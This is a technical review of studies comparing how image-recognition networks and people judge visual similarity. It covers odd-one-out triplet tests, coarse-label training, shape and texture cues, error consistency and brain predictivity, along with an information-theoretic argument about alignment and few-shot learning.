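In Avitan and Golan's results on the human data, the 20 models agreed with people on an average of 43.2% of triplets without any fitting. The average rose to 49.4% with a separate weight for each number and to 55.5% with a full linear transformation. By a rough estimate, separate weights closed a quarter of the distance to the noise ceiling, and the full transformation closed half.

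In one sense, even a full transformation $W$ only reweights the representation. The similarities depend on $W^\top W$, and any matrix of this form amounts to choosing new perpendicular axes and giving each a weight of zero or more. The transformation can't add a distinction between images that the representation lacks. It also needs few axes. When Avitan and Golan allowed only 30 numbers per image after the transformation, the average was 55.7%, within a fraction of a point of the average with the full transformation. Most of what people use to choose the odd one out therefore fits into a small part of each model's representation, and the rest can outweigh it in the original distances.

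The remaining half could have several causes. The models may lack some distinctions that people make, as seems likely for sports-related objects in ImageNet networks. They may encode others in a form that only a nonlinear transformation could recover, and Muttenthaler and colleagues didn't try one. There may also be too little human data to find the best transformation for new objects.

These results support part of the shared-structure explanation. Accurate models contain human-like structure, and their original distances give it too little weight. But reweighting can't establish the other part of the explanation, that this structure makes the models accurate, because it only tests whether structure can be recovered, not whether a classifier uses it. A transformation that raises the alignment score may harm classification if it shrinks directions that the classifier needs. The models' greater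 similarity after fitting isn't evidence for shared dimensions either. Avitan and Golan fitted all of them to the same human judgments, which would make their arrangements more similar even if the models had used different features to match those judgments.

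## Broad categories and fine distinctions

Reweighting the models' representations closes about half of the gap between models and people, but it doesn't explain why training produces the wrong weights. One explanation is that alignment scores and classification accuracy depend on different levels of detail. Someone picking the odd one out of a lizard, a teapot and a truck must rely on broad properties, such as whether a thing is alive, while a classifier choosing among ImageNet's labels has to tell one breed of dog from another. A model could therefore separate breeds very well without arranging animals, kitchenware and vehicles sensibly.

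### The distinctions that each test requires

Random THINGS triplets seldom include two objects from the same category. If the 1,854 objects were divided into categories of 50 objects each, about 92% of random triplets would contain objects from three different categories, and fewer than one in a thousand would contain three from the same category. These figures are rough because the real categories vary in size.

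Training on ImageNet labels penalizes all wrong answers equally, so it doesn't reward a model for placing terriers nearer to spaniels than to trucks. Similar classes are also the hardest to tell apart, so much of the later training probably goes into separating them.

A simple model shows how far the two tests can come apart. Let the representation of an image be

$$x = a\,u_g + b\,v_c,$$

where $u_g$ is a direction shared by everything in a broad group $g$, $v_c$ is a direction peculiar to the class $c$, and all these directions have length one and are perpendicular. Two images from different classes in the same group then have a cosine similarity of $a^2/(a^2+b^2)$, and two images from different groups have a similarity of zero. A linear classifier that uses $v_c$ as its weights for class $c$ gets every image right as long as $b$ is positive, even if $a$ is zero. When $a$ equals $b$, members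 of a group have a similarity of 0.5. When $a$ is a quarter of $b$, the similarity drops to 0.06, and an accidental resemblance such as a shared background colour can easily outweigh it.

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* gives a real example of this. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, images of lizards lay close to images of some plants and fruits because they had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

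### Levels, a test with three kinds of triplet

The same paper, published in *Nature* in 2025, introduced a dataset called Levels that varies the level of detail. Its images come from ImageNet, which has so many dog and bird classes that random sampling would overrepresent them. The researchers therefore merged related classes into 717 superclasses, with all dog breeds in one, and sampled the superclasses equally. Coarse triplets show images from three different categories, fine triplets show three images from a single category, and class-boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another.

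The final dataset has answers from 473 people, who each judged 330 triplets, and five people judged each triplet. To measure human reliability, the researchers compared each person's answer with the majority answer of the other four. The two matched 89.21% of the time on class-boundary triplets, 65.92% on fine triplets and 61.92% on coarse triplets. People took longest over the coarse triplets, with a median of 3.25 seconds compared with 2.04 at class boundaries. Coarse comparisons are therefore difficult. Without a shared category to guide them, people have to decide which of several resemblances matters most.

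The researchers scored models against the majority of all five people, so a model can do better than the human figure.

| Model | Training data | Coarse | Fine | Class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, small | ImageNet | 40.08% | 51.30% | 92.23% |
| Vision transformer, base | ImageNet | 36.10% | 46.04% | 88.73% |
| Vision transformer, large | ImageNet | 35.45% | 40.75% | 93.67% |
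| DINOv1 | ImageNet without labels | 52.44% | 62.92% | 90.09% |
| DINOv2 | Larger set without labels | 57.38% | 57.72% | 89.74% |
| SigLIP | Captioned images | 46.88% | 53.44% | 81.96% |
| CapPa | Captioned images | 42.99% | 49.36% | 70.37% |
| Human reliability | | 61.92% | 65.92% | 89.21% |

On class-boundary triplets, the three classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels match people about as well as people match each other, but on coarse triplets they are within seven points of chance. The large classifier has the highest class-boundary score in the table and the lowest scores on the other two kinds of triplet. SigLIP, which learned to match images with captions, also does well at class boundaries, while CapPa, which learned to write captions, does noticeably worse.

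Disagreement among people lowers the scores on coarse triplets, but it can't explain a difference this large. The base-sized classifier scores 99% of the way from chance to human reliability on class-boundary triplets, but only 10% of the way on coarse triplets.

The models' uncertainty shows a similar pattern. The researchers measured how evenly balanced a model's three similarities were in each triplet and correlated this with how long people took to answer. For coarse triplets the correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.18, so the triplets people found difficult were barely more ambiguous for the models than the others. At class boundaries the correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.43.

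The researchers also gave the test to two multimodal language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered in words. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the better of the two, scored 61.3% on both coarse and fine triplets and 89.9% at class boundaries. On coarse triplets it did better than every model in the table. These answers don't show how the models arrange the images internally, because a language model can reason about the pictures before it answers. Newer versions have since replaced both models.

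### Why fine triplets are hard too

Most models don't do well on fine triplets, although they should if they simply specialized in fine detail. One reason is that fine triplets in Levels require finer distinctions than ImageNet's labels do. The three images in each triplet come from one class, so they might show three terriers of the same breed. A classifier has to give them all the same label, and the simplest way to do that is to ignore their differences. Levels has no triplets of a terrier, a spaniel and a poodle, which would test the distinctions that ImageNet training rewards most directly.

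A more accurate explanation is therefore that ImageNet's labels require a model to separate classes at one level of detail but do not constrain how it arranges images above and below that level. This fits the classifiers' high scores at class boundaries and low scores elsewhere. It also fits DINOv1's score of 62.92% on fine triplets, the best in the table, because training without labels does not reward a model for discarding the differences within a class.

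Other data cover the missing level, with mixed results. In the ImageNet judgments collected by Roads and Love, which contain many comparisons between similar images, ResNet-50 covered about 82% of the distance from chance to the performance of a model fitted directly to people's answers. On the THINGS triplets, a ResNet-50 covered about 57% of the equivalent distance. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it favours the level-of-detail explanation. The similarity ratings of Peterson and colleagues support it less. The unweighted VGG network did about as well on their mixed set of photographs as it did, on average, on the sets that each covered one domain. The *Nature* paper's researchers tested the seven models in the table on the same ratings. Five agreed with people better within single domains than on the mixed set, but the correlations within domains were only 0.22 to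 0.47.

Classifiers do capture some information about broad categories. In the CIFAR-100 control, more accurate networks were better at finding the image from a different broad group. Higher accuracy seems to stop helping when all three images come from different groups, as they do in most THINGS triplets.

### Networks trained on eight classes

If fine labels don't constrain the broad arrangement, training on broad labels should improve it. Comparing existing datasets can't settle this, because their images differ as well as their labels. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* compared four network designs trained on ImageNet with the same designs trained on Ecoset, which has 565 classes. It concludes that ImageNet gives better alignment in most cases, probably because it has more classes. But each dataset gives better alignment in six of the 12 comparisons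 the paper reports, and on coarse triplets three of the four designs did better with Ecoset.

Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *An extremely coarse feedback signal is sufficient for learning human-aligned visual representations*, kept the photographs the same and changed only the labels. They began with a pretrained source network, such as CLIP, and computed its representation of every ImageNet photograph. They then found the principal components of these representations and split the photographs at the median of each component. The first component divides them into two halves, the second divides them again in a different way, and so on. If $b_j$ is 1 for a photograph above the median on component $j$ and 0 otherwise, its label is

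$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{n} 2^{\,n-j}\,b_j.$$

Each photograph gets one of eight labels, numbered from 0 to 7, based on its values of 0 or 1 on three components. For example, a photograph with the values 1, 0 and 1 gets the label 5. Each of the eight classes contains between 94,000 and 221,000 photographs. The first component of CLIP roughly separates natural things from manufactured ones.

Eight classes carry no more information than three yes-or-no answers. Mehta and Bonner also made a set of classes by hand from three such questions: whether a thing is natural or manufactured, whether it fits in one hand, and whether it belongs indoors or outdoors. A language model drafted the answers for each ImageNet class, and the researchers corrected them.

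New networks then learned to predict the coarse labels from scratch, without access to the source network's representations. Most were convolutional networks similar to AlexNet. Mehta and Bonner measured alignment by using RSA to compare the networks with a table of human similarities derived from the THINGS triplets. They used 370 objects to choose each network's best layer and reported that layer's score on the other 1,484.

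Networks trained on only two classes derived from CLIP matched people's judgments much better than networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The scores rose further with four and eight classes, then levelled off. On one set of objects, the correlation with human similarity judgments was 0.576 for a network trained on eight classes and 0.392 for one trained on 1,000. The eight-class network captured people's judgments better for 82% of the individual objects.

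It also scored higher than all ten pretrained networks in the comparison, which included DINOv3 and two versions of CLIP. So a network that received only three bits of information per photograph from CLIP agreed with people better than CLIP did. The researchers did not test these differences for statistical significance, and nobody had reweighted the ten networks to fit human judgments. Three other designs, ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, also agreed with people better after training on coarse labels than on 1,000 classes.

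Coarse training also needed few photographs. With ten photographs per ImageNet class, about 1% of the training set, networks trained on coarse labels still agreed with people better than the 1,000-class network trained on the full set. But the coarse labels depended on much more data, because the source network had already learned from a large collection and the principal components came from all of ImageNet. A small set of photographs is therefore enough once the boundaries between broad categories are known.

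### Which part of the result comes from coarseness

How well networks trained on coarse labels agree with brain recordings depends on how the labels divide the photographs. When Mehta and Bonner split the photographs by the principal components of their raw pixels, which mostly reflect colour and layout, the resulting networks agreed far less with recordings from people and monkeys. But networks trained on eight classes derived from CLIP or AlexNet matched the 1,000-class network's agreement with high-level visual areas.

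Labels derived from DINOv3, which learned without captions or labels, also gave better agreement with human similarity judgments than 1,000-class training once there were at least eight classes. This suggests that the benefit of coarse labels doesn't come only from human knowledge passed on by CLIP, which learned from captions that people wrote, or AlexNet, which learned from labels that people chose. Labels from WordNet, a dictionary-like hierarchy of nouns, beat 1,000-class training only from ten classes upward, so the success of the smallest label sets depends on a good choice of class boundaries.

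A coarsely trained network might also be just a simplified version of a 1,000-class network. To test this, Mehta and Bonner reduced both to their largest principal components and compared them again. If the broad arrangement dominated the 1,000-class network and fine detail obscured it, the two should have scored alike when only a few components remained. Instead, the coarsely trained network agreed better with people when three or more components were kept.

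This control shows that the largest directions of variation in a 1,000-class network aren't the ones that matter most to people. The human-like directions could still be present with low variance. In that case, a linear transformation fitted to human judgments could enlarge them, whereas keeping only the largest components discards them. The researchers also compared the two networks at the layer that suited the coarsely trained one. When they predicted brain activity using regression, which allows reweighting, coarsely trained networks only approached the 1,000-class network at eight classes and matched it at 32. So part of what coarse training changes may be how strongly each direction is weighted.

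The size of the advantage also depends on how the 1,000-class network was trained. Mehta and Bonner trained all their networks with label smoothing, which had lowered alignment in Muttenthaler and colleagues' comparison. Label smoothing pushes a network to treat all wrong classes alike, which could damage broad relations more among 1,000 classes than among eight. Training the 1,000-class network without it might narrow the gap but probably wouldn't close it, since the eight-class network also beat pretrained networks that other groups had trained in other ways.

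The human data are also weighted towards broad distinctions. They come from the THINGS triplets, and Mehta and Bonner averaged each network's activity over all the photographs of an object before computing similarities, which removes most of the variation within an object category. Their networks are the most human-like of those tested at comparing kinds of objects. It is unknown whether they would also agree with people about three photographs of the same kind of object, as in the fine triplets of Levels.

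### Whether these networks can make fine distinctions

The eight-class networks seem to reverse the original puzzle, in which accurate classifiers often have low alignment scores. These networks have high scores but never learned to distinguish finer categories. Mehta and Bonner did not measure how well the networks could make such distinctions, however. They tested each network only on the classes it had learned, so an eight-class network had to choose among eight labels, and they didn't train a probe to classify ImageNet's 1,000 classes from its representations. They do acknowledge that recognizing finer categories must require further learning.

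If the representation recorded only which of the eight broad classes an image belonged to, a probe could do no better at fine classification than name the most common ImageNet class in each. With equally large ImageNet classes, it would be right on at most 8 in 1,000 images. Real networks retain much more than the labels require, and fine classification depends on how much they retain.

Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, provide indirect evidence. They trained a vision transformer on ImageNet-21K with labels at different levels of the WordNet hierarchy, then trained it further on the standard 1,000 classes:

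| Classes in the first stage of training | Final accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes |
|---|---|
| 21,843 | 82.51% |
| 2,281 | 80.26% |
| 519 | 77.53% |
| 160 | 75.53% |
| 38 | 72.75% |

The same design reached 77.91% when it trained only on the 1,000 classes. Starting with 38 classes therefore gave lower accuracy than skipping the first stage, even though that stage used about ten times as many images. These figures probably understate the harm from coarse labels, because the network could learn distinctions in the second stage that it had missed in the first. A classification probe on a frozen network would not allow this.

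Hong and colleagues also explained why coarse labels can have this effect, with a proof for a simple two-layer network. In their model, each image contains features common to its broad class and rarer features of its subclass. The common features are enough to predict a coarse label, so the network learns those well but not the rarer ones. It then fails on images that lack the common features. Training on subclass labels makes it learn both. Xu, Qian and colleagues (2020) likewise found in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* that networks trained only with coarse labels often fail to learn the patterns needed for finer classes.

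However, Huh and colleagues found that convolutional networks trained on coarse classes still learned features useful for telling fine ones apart, as summarized in *Inter- and Intra-domain Knowledge Transfer for Related Tasks in Deep Character Recognition* (2020). Training on fine labels doesn't always help with broad classes. In *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025), networks sorted images into two broad classes of four subclasses each. Networks that first learned the subclasses were more accurate when there was little training data, but less accurate when there was more.

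A probe on an eight-class network would most likely do far better than 0.8% but clearly worse than a network trained on 1,000 classes. The experiment would take few resources, and until someone runs it, the reverse pattern is only partly established.

### What this means for shared structure

Shared dimensions mostly reflect kinds of objects, so the broad groups that coarse training emphasizes may make up much of the structure that accurate models share with people. That would support the claim that accurate models contain human-like structure but give it too little weight. Coarse training would then increase that weight without using human similarity judgments.

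But the same results weaken the claim that this structure makes models accurate. Knowing that something is an animal isn't enough to identify its breed. If the human-like structure measured by THINGS consists mostly of broad groups, accuracy on 1,000 classes must come largely from finer distinctions that the alignment score hardly measures. The shared-structure explanation could still hold if models also share those finer distinctions. Researchers could test this by running the removal experiment separately for broad and fine shared dimensions.

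However, a model can score high on both alignment and accuracy, as the giant vision transformer does. Fine labels seem to leave the broad arrangement undetermined, so a human-like one is still possible.

It is harder to say what determines the broad arrangement, because the level of detail in the training signal doesn't predict it reliably. DINOv1 has the same architecture as the base-sized classifier in Levels and learned from the same ImageNet photographs. It had no broad categories to learn from, yet it scored 16 points higher than the classifier on coarse triplets. But among ResNet-50s tested on THINGS, the standard classifier scored higher than the networks trained without labels. Changing only the training objective also moved a ResNet-50's score by several points. A small vision transformer scored higher after training on ImageNet-21K, which has finer labels but also more images.

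## Classifying by cues that people do not use

The explanations based on weighting and level of detail both assume that accurate models contain much of the information people use to compare objects. A rival explanation is that many models classify well by using cues that people ignore. If so, a low alignment score would reflect a real difference in how a model recognizes objects, and correcting the weighting would not remove that difference.

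A benchmark can't rule this out, because its test photographs come from the same sources as its training photographs. If cows usually stand on grass in both, grass identifies a cow as well as horns do. Let $h$ be a cue that people use and $m$ a cue that they ignore. Each is +1 for cows and −1 for camels, and a classifier answers "cow" when

$$\alpha h + \beta m > 0.$$

On the benchmark, the two cues always agree, so the classifier gets every image right whether it uses only $h$, only $m$ or any positive mixture. In a photo of a cow on a beach, $m$ changes sign, and the classifier is right only if $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$.

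Ordinary training does not favour the cues that people use. A network also receives every pixel at full sharpness, so it can easily learn fine patterns that people barely notice. The ImageNet vision transformer that placed lizards near plants and fruits may be an example. Researchers have studied how common this is by separating the cues, comparing the mistakes that people and models make, and mapping the parts of an image that matter to each.

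### Texture against shape

In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which two cues disagree, such as the outline of a cat filled with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to produce 1,280 such pictures from 16 classes. If a viewer names the class of the shape $n_s$ times and the class of the texture $n_t$ times, the shape bias is

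$$\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

People have a shape bias of about 0.96. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) reports that a standard ResNet-50 chooses the texture on 70–80% of trials. The 2019 result became the best-known evidence that networks and people recognize objects differently.

Later researchers found serious faults in the test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture covers the background as well as the object, which strengthens its signal. The human participants also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Doshi and colleagues tested ordinary networks on pictures without the background texture. This raised the networks' shape bias as much as training on restyled images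 had raised it on the original pictures.

Many of the pictures are also hard to recognize. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the cues. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the participants' agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. When convolutional networks could choose from all of ImageNet's classes, they identified the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. The shape bias leaves out the remaining three quarters of the pictures. A network that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures therefore gets the same score as one that recognizes 80% of shapes and 20% of textures.

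Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead. They cut pictures into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape, and used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. In other versions, they smoothed the surfaces to reduce texture or removed the colour. Twenty people and 12 networks then sorted the pictures into 16 classes. The table shows the share of their original accuracy that the people and networks kept.

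| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 did very badly on pictures whose pieces had been shuffled. Shuffling keeps the texture within each piece, so the network seems to depend on local shape, such as the edges and parts of an object, more than on texture. It still differs from people, who recognized most of the shuffled pictures, even though accuracy on the original pictures was similar (95% for the network and 97% for people). The size of the difference is uncertain because shuffling also creates artificial edges, and some modern training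 methods alter images in similar ways.

Kim and colleagues built a test with 6,000 pictures, each showing either a shape without its texture or a texture without its shape. Among 32 ResNet-50s that differed only in training, the more accurate ones tended to be better at recognizing both. This suggests that higher accuracy comes from using more cues rather than from replacing shape with texture, although the test doesn't measure which cue a network follows when the two conflict.

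CLIP's results do not fit the rival explanation well. CLIP responded to the loss of each cue almost exactly as people did, yet CLIP models have low odd-one-out scores before reweighting. Those low scores are therefore poor evidence that CLIP recognizes objects by cues that people do not use.

### Mistakes on the same images

If a model and a person use the same cues, they should tend to fail on the same pictures. Error consistency measures this as

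$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give this number a concrete meaning. Suppose that one observer copies the other's result, right or wrong, on some pictures and answers independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, $\kappa$ is the share copied.

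Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 models with people in 2021, using sketches, silhouettes and photographs altered by noise, blur and other distortions. People agreed with one another more than any model agreed with them. Klein and colleagues reanalysed the data by repeatedly resampling the trials, and this gap remained. But every model's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. With 400 trials, an interval can be 0.2 wide, about as large as the gap between people and models in the original study.

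Newer comparisons still find a gap. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found error consistencies between 0.15 and 0.45 on *LAION-C*, a set of distortions meant to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web images. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) grouped 65 distortion conditions by how much they lowered human accuracy, to compare models at similar levels of human difficulty. Models trained on images and text were the most consistently human-like, but none matched the error consistency between people. Under mild distortion, though, several models came close to people on a stricter measure, which counts how often two observers give the same wrong answer.

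Error consistency depends partly on accuracy. A model that makes no mistakes scores zero with anyone who makes some, whatever cues it uses. Qian and colleagues attribute part of the low consistency in earlier studies to such differences in accuracy. In their monkey data, the average $\kappa$ was 0.13 between networks and monkeys and 0.22 between the two monkeys, a fairly small gap. As models become more accurate than people on a test, low error consistency becomes weaker evidence that they use cues that people do not.

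### Blurring the input

The people in the 2021 comparison saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise that interrupted further processing. The models received the whole picture at full sharpness. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, February 2026) tested how much this difference mattered. Without retraining the models, the researchers blurred the pictures with a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail and keeps the broad pattern.

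| | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, sharp images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |

Blurring the images closed more than half of the gap between the error consistency of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, with people and that of people with one another. The previous record was held by Imagen, an image generator that can also classify. Other researchers had suggested that learning to generate images made Imagen more human-like, but it also shrinks its input to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail as blurring does. When Wolff and colleagues shrank OpenCLIP's input in the same way, its error consistency rose to 0.35, higher than Imagen's.

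The blurred model's accuracy also fell to exactly the human level, which could raise error consistency by itself. The upper limit given earlier suggests that this isn't the main cause of the increase. When accuracies differ by six points, the limit is $(1-0.06)^2/(1+0.06^2)$, or about 0.88, well above the original score of 0.28. However, the averages may hide larger differences in accuracy under particular distortions.

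Wolff and colleagues chose the blur strength to fit the human answers, but a filter from earlier vision research worked nearly as well, with an error consistency of 0.365. That filter was based on people's sensitivity to coarse and fine patterns during a brief glimpse. Much of the difference in behaviour therefore seems to come from the detail that reaches the recognition system. As the rival explanation predicts, the unblurred model uses detail that people can't use in a glimpse. But it must also have learned more human-like cues, because it can use them on blurred images without retraining.

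This result can't explain low odd-one-out scores in the same way, because people in those experiments could look at the pictures for longer. In Levels, they typically took two to three seconds to answer. The rise in shape bias also calls for caution, because blurring destroys much of the texture and leaves the model little besides shape to use.

### The regions that people and models rely on

In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared maps of the image regions important to people and to networks. The human maps came from ClickMe, a game in which people reveal parts of a picture to help a partner recognize it. People mostly chose parts of the object, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel. For each of 84 networks, the researchers mapped how strongly a small change in each pixel would affect the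 output. They correlated these maps with the human ones and divided the result by the correlation between groups of people.

DenseNet121 matched people best, at 38%, and networks with higher ImageNet accuracy matched less well. ConvNeXt had the highest accuracy, 85.8%, but its match was only 22%. BagNet33, which classifies from small patches of the image, had the same match with an accuracy of 63%. Half of the networks did no better than the average human map, which mainly highlights the centre of the picture, whatever the picture contains. A similar trade-off appeared with a second set of human maps and in an experiment in which 199 people had to recognize animals from partly hidden pictures.

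*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) extended the ClickMe comparison to newer networks. A ResNet trained to resist adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations designed to cause mistakes, now matched the human maps best. More accurate networks matched them much less well, and some relied on backgrounds or watermarks. Fel and colleagues had also shown that training on the human maps can improve both the match and the accuracy, so the trade-off can be avoided.

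These results fit the rival explanation well, but the maps are indirect evidence. A pixel map shows where a tiny change would most affect the network's output, and the network may not need that region for recognition. The human maps record what people think would help someone else, not necessarily what they use themselves. Hiding regions and measuring the loss of accuracy is a more direct test, so the experiment with partly hidden pictures is important support for the maps.

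### Images that match only for the model

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather and colleagues looked for differences that people notice but that barely change a model's response. Starting from noise, they adjusted an image until it produced nearly the same activity in a chosen layer as a natural photograph. The two images are metamers for that layer, meaning that the rest of the network responds to them in nearly the same way. They did the same with sounds.

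People often couldn't recognize metamers from late layers, even though the model gave them the same label as the original. The model had discarded information that people need and kept information that means little to them. Training against adversarial changes made the metamers easier to recognize, but the model still differed from people. In 2025, Linsley, Feng and Serre still listed metamers among the phenomena that networks capture only with special methods.

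Other models often failed to recognize the metamers too, and the metamers that other models recognized more easily were also easier for people. Much of what each model discards is therefore specific to that model. This is close to the claim that accurate models share human-like structure and add structure of their own, although here models differ in what they discard as well as in what they represent.

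### Better classifiers as models of the visual cortex

If accurate networks increasingly use cues that people do not use, they should also become worse at predicting brain activity. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) tested 135 networks on recordings from two monkeys. The monkeys looked at different points in each picture, which let the researchers map which parts of it drove each neuron. More accurate networks tended to predict the neurons' responses less well. The neurons responded to faces and objects, but the parts of an accurate ResNet that fitted them best often responded to the background.

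In 2025 Linsley and colleagues found that, on the Brain-Score data, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy predicted the high-level visual cortex better up to about 70% accuracy, and worse beyond that. A network from 2023 with superhuman accuracy predicted the recordings from the 2023 study no better than a small network from 2019. Architecture, size and training data no longer explained the differences among the more accurate networks. Linsley and colleagues conclude that neuroscience can't rely on commercial progress in AI to produce better models of vision.

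Gokce and colleagues reached a different result in November 2026, using eight sets of recordings. Accuracy correlated with average brain alignment at 0.67 among 142 ImageNet networks with at least 40% accuracy, and at 0.72 among 124 networks trained on Ecoset. The slope was positive but shallower than among weaker networks. Because the range starts at 40%, the relationship could still reverse above 70%, so these correlations don't directly refute the turning point.

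The two groups also tested different models on different data. Gokce and colleagues mainly trained their own networks under controlled conditions, whereas Linsley and colleagues used public models whose training differed in many ways. The 2023 recordings covered only 14 pictures per monkey, while most of the eight later datasets covered thousands.

The downward trend lines in the 2025 analysis are weaker evidence for a decline than they look. They follow the Pareto frontier, which contains only networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and alignment. Along this frontier, a more accurate network must have lower alignment, or the less accurate one would not be on it, so the lines have to slope downward. The finding that the most accurate networks all scored below the earlier peak is more informative, and it supports a plateau more firmly than a general decline.

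### Where the predictions differ

Three kinds of model can have low alignment scores, and they should behave differently in two tests. One test uses images in which the cues that people ignore no longer predict the label. The other fits a linear reweighting to human judgments.

| The model | When the ignored cues stop working | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks the cues that people use | Accuracy falls sharply | Alignment stays low |
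| Contains them, but classifies by others | Accuracy falls sharply | Alignment rises |
| Contains and uses them, but gives them little weight in its distances | Accuracy holds up | Alignment rises |

The first two rows are versions of the rival explanation, and the last row is the shared-structure explanation. A drop in accuracy is weaker evidence than no drop, because a distortion can also damage the cues that people use.

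The prediction about distribution shift was correct for many networks trained only on ImageNet. The basic ResNet-50, for example, lost most of its accuracy on shuffled pictures that people could usually recognize. But the prediction has largely failed for the biggest models. OpenCLIP correctly classified 78% of the altered images in the study by Wolff and colleagues, and a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters classified 80%, compared with 72% for people. People saw the images only briefly, and models trained on billions of web images have probably seen similar alterations. Still, a model that depended on a few fragile cues should not do this well on sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs alike.

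Reweighting divides the models in much the same way. It brought a large CLIP model fairly near the noise ceiling on the odd-one-out task but left a large vision transformer trained only on ImageNet well below it. Part of the ImageNet model's low score therefore remains after reweighting, as expected if the model lacks some of the cues that people use. In the brain data, the regression already reweights each network's features, so the decline that Linsley and colleagues report would also remain after reweighting. The results of Gokce and colleagues make that less certain.

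The rival explanation therefore works best for networks trained only on ImageNet, but even there it explains only part of the low scores, because reweighting raises them considerably. CLIP models fit the last row of the table better. They handle most alterations, lose accuracy much as people do when a cue is removed, and give answers that match people's far more often after reweighting. Their behaviour still differs from people's partly because they extract more detail from an image than people can in a fifth of a second.

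## The argument that middling alignment is worse than low alignment

The correlations reported so far describe straight-line relations between alignment and performance, so they can miss a curved one. If models with very high and very low alignment both performed well and those in between performed badly, the overall correlation could be close to zero. It would be negative in a study of mostly low-alignment models and positive in a study of mostly high-alignment ones. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) proposed such a U-shaped curve to reconcile the conflicting results about whether alignment helps. They derived it from information theory and tested it mainly on few-shot learning, in which a model learns a new class from a handful of labelled examples.

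The argument starts from the premise that people learn from one another more easily when they see the same things as similar. A 16th-century alchemist who watched a modern chemist demonstrate a reaction would probably draw the wrong lessons, because he would be wrong about which other substances behave the same way.

### Learning from yes-or-no answers

The theory treats learning as a game between a teacher, Alice, and a student, Bob. Both know the same $n$ objects, but each has a separate representation of them. Alice sees a new object that Bob can't see, and Bob has to work out where it belongs among the others. Alice can only answer questions such as "Is the new object closer to the dog than to the truck?" Each answer gives Bob one bit of information, which lets him rule out every position on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two objects.

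If the objects lay along a line, each well-chosen question would halve the remaining positions, so Bob could place the new object among 1,000 others with about ten answers. In $d$ dimensions, the number of answers needed grows at least in proportion to $d\log n$, according to an earlier result by Jamieson and Nowak.

A class label fits into this game because it amounts to a bundle of such answers. The label "tiger" tells a model that the image is closer to tigers than to zebras, closer to tigers than to horses, and so on, as Sucholutsky and Griffiths explain in *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?*

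This works well only if Bob's representation agrees with Alice's. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the two disagree about a random triplet, so that their alignment is $1-\epsilon$. When they disagree, Alice's answer points Bob to the wrong side of his own space, just as if someone had flipped the answer on its way to him. Information theory has a standard model of a line that flips each bit with probability $\epsilon$. The most information that one answer can carry over it, called the capacity, is

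$$C = 1 - H(\epsilon), \qquad H(\epsilon) = -\epsilon\log_2\epsilon - (1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon).$$

Bob therefore needs at least $1/C$ answers for every useful bit. The table shows what this means for a message of ten bits.

| Share of answers flipped | Capacity per answer | Answers needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 19 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 84 |
| 0.5 | 0 | No number is enough |
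| 0.9 | 0.53 | 19 |

Bob learns nothing from Alice's answers when the flip rate is 0.5. Her answers are as useful at 0.9 as at 0.1, because Bob can reverse every answer once he knows most of them are wrong. According to the theorem, whichever of two students has a flip rate farther from 0.5 needs fewer answers. Few-shot performance plotted against alignment should therefore form a U, with its lowest point where teacher and student agree on half of the triplets.

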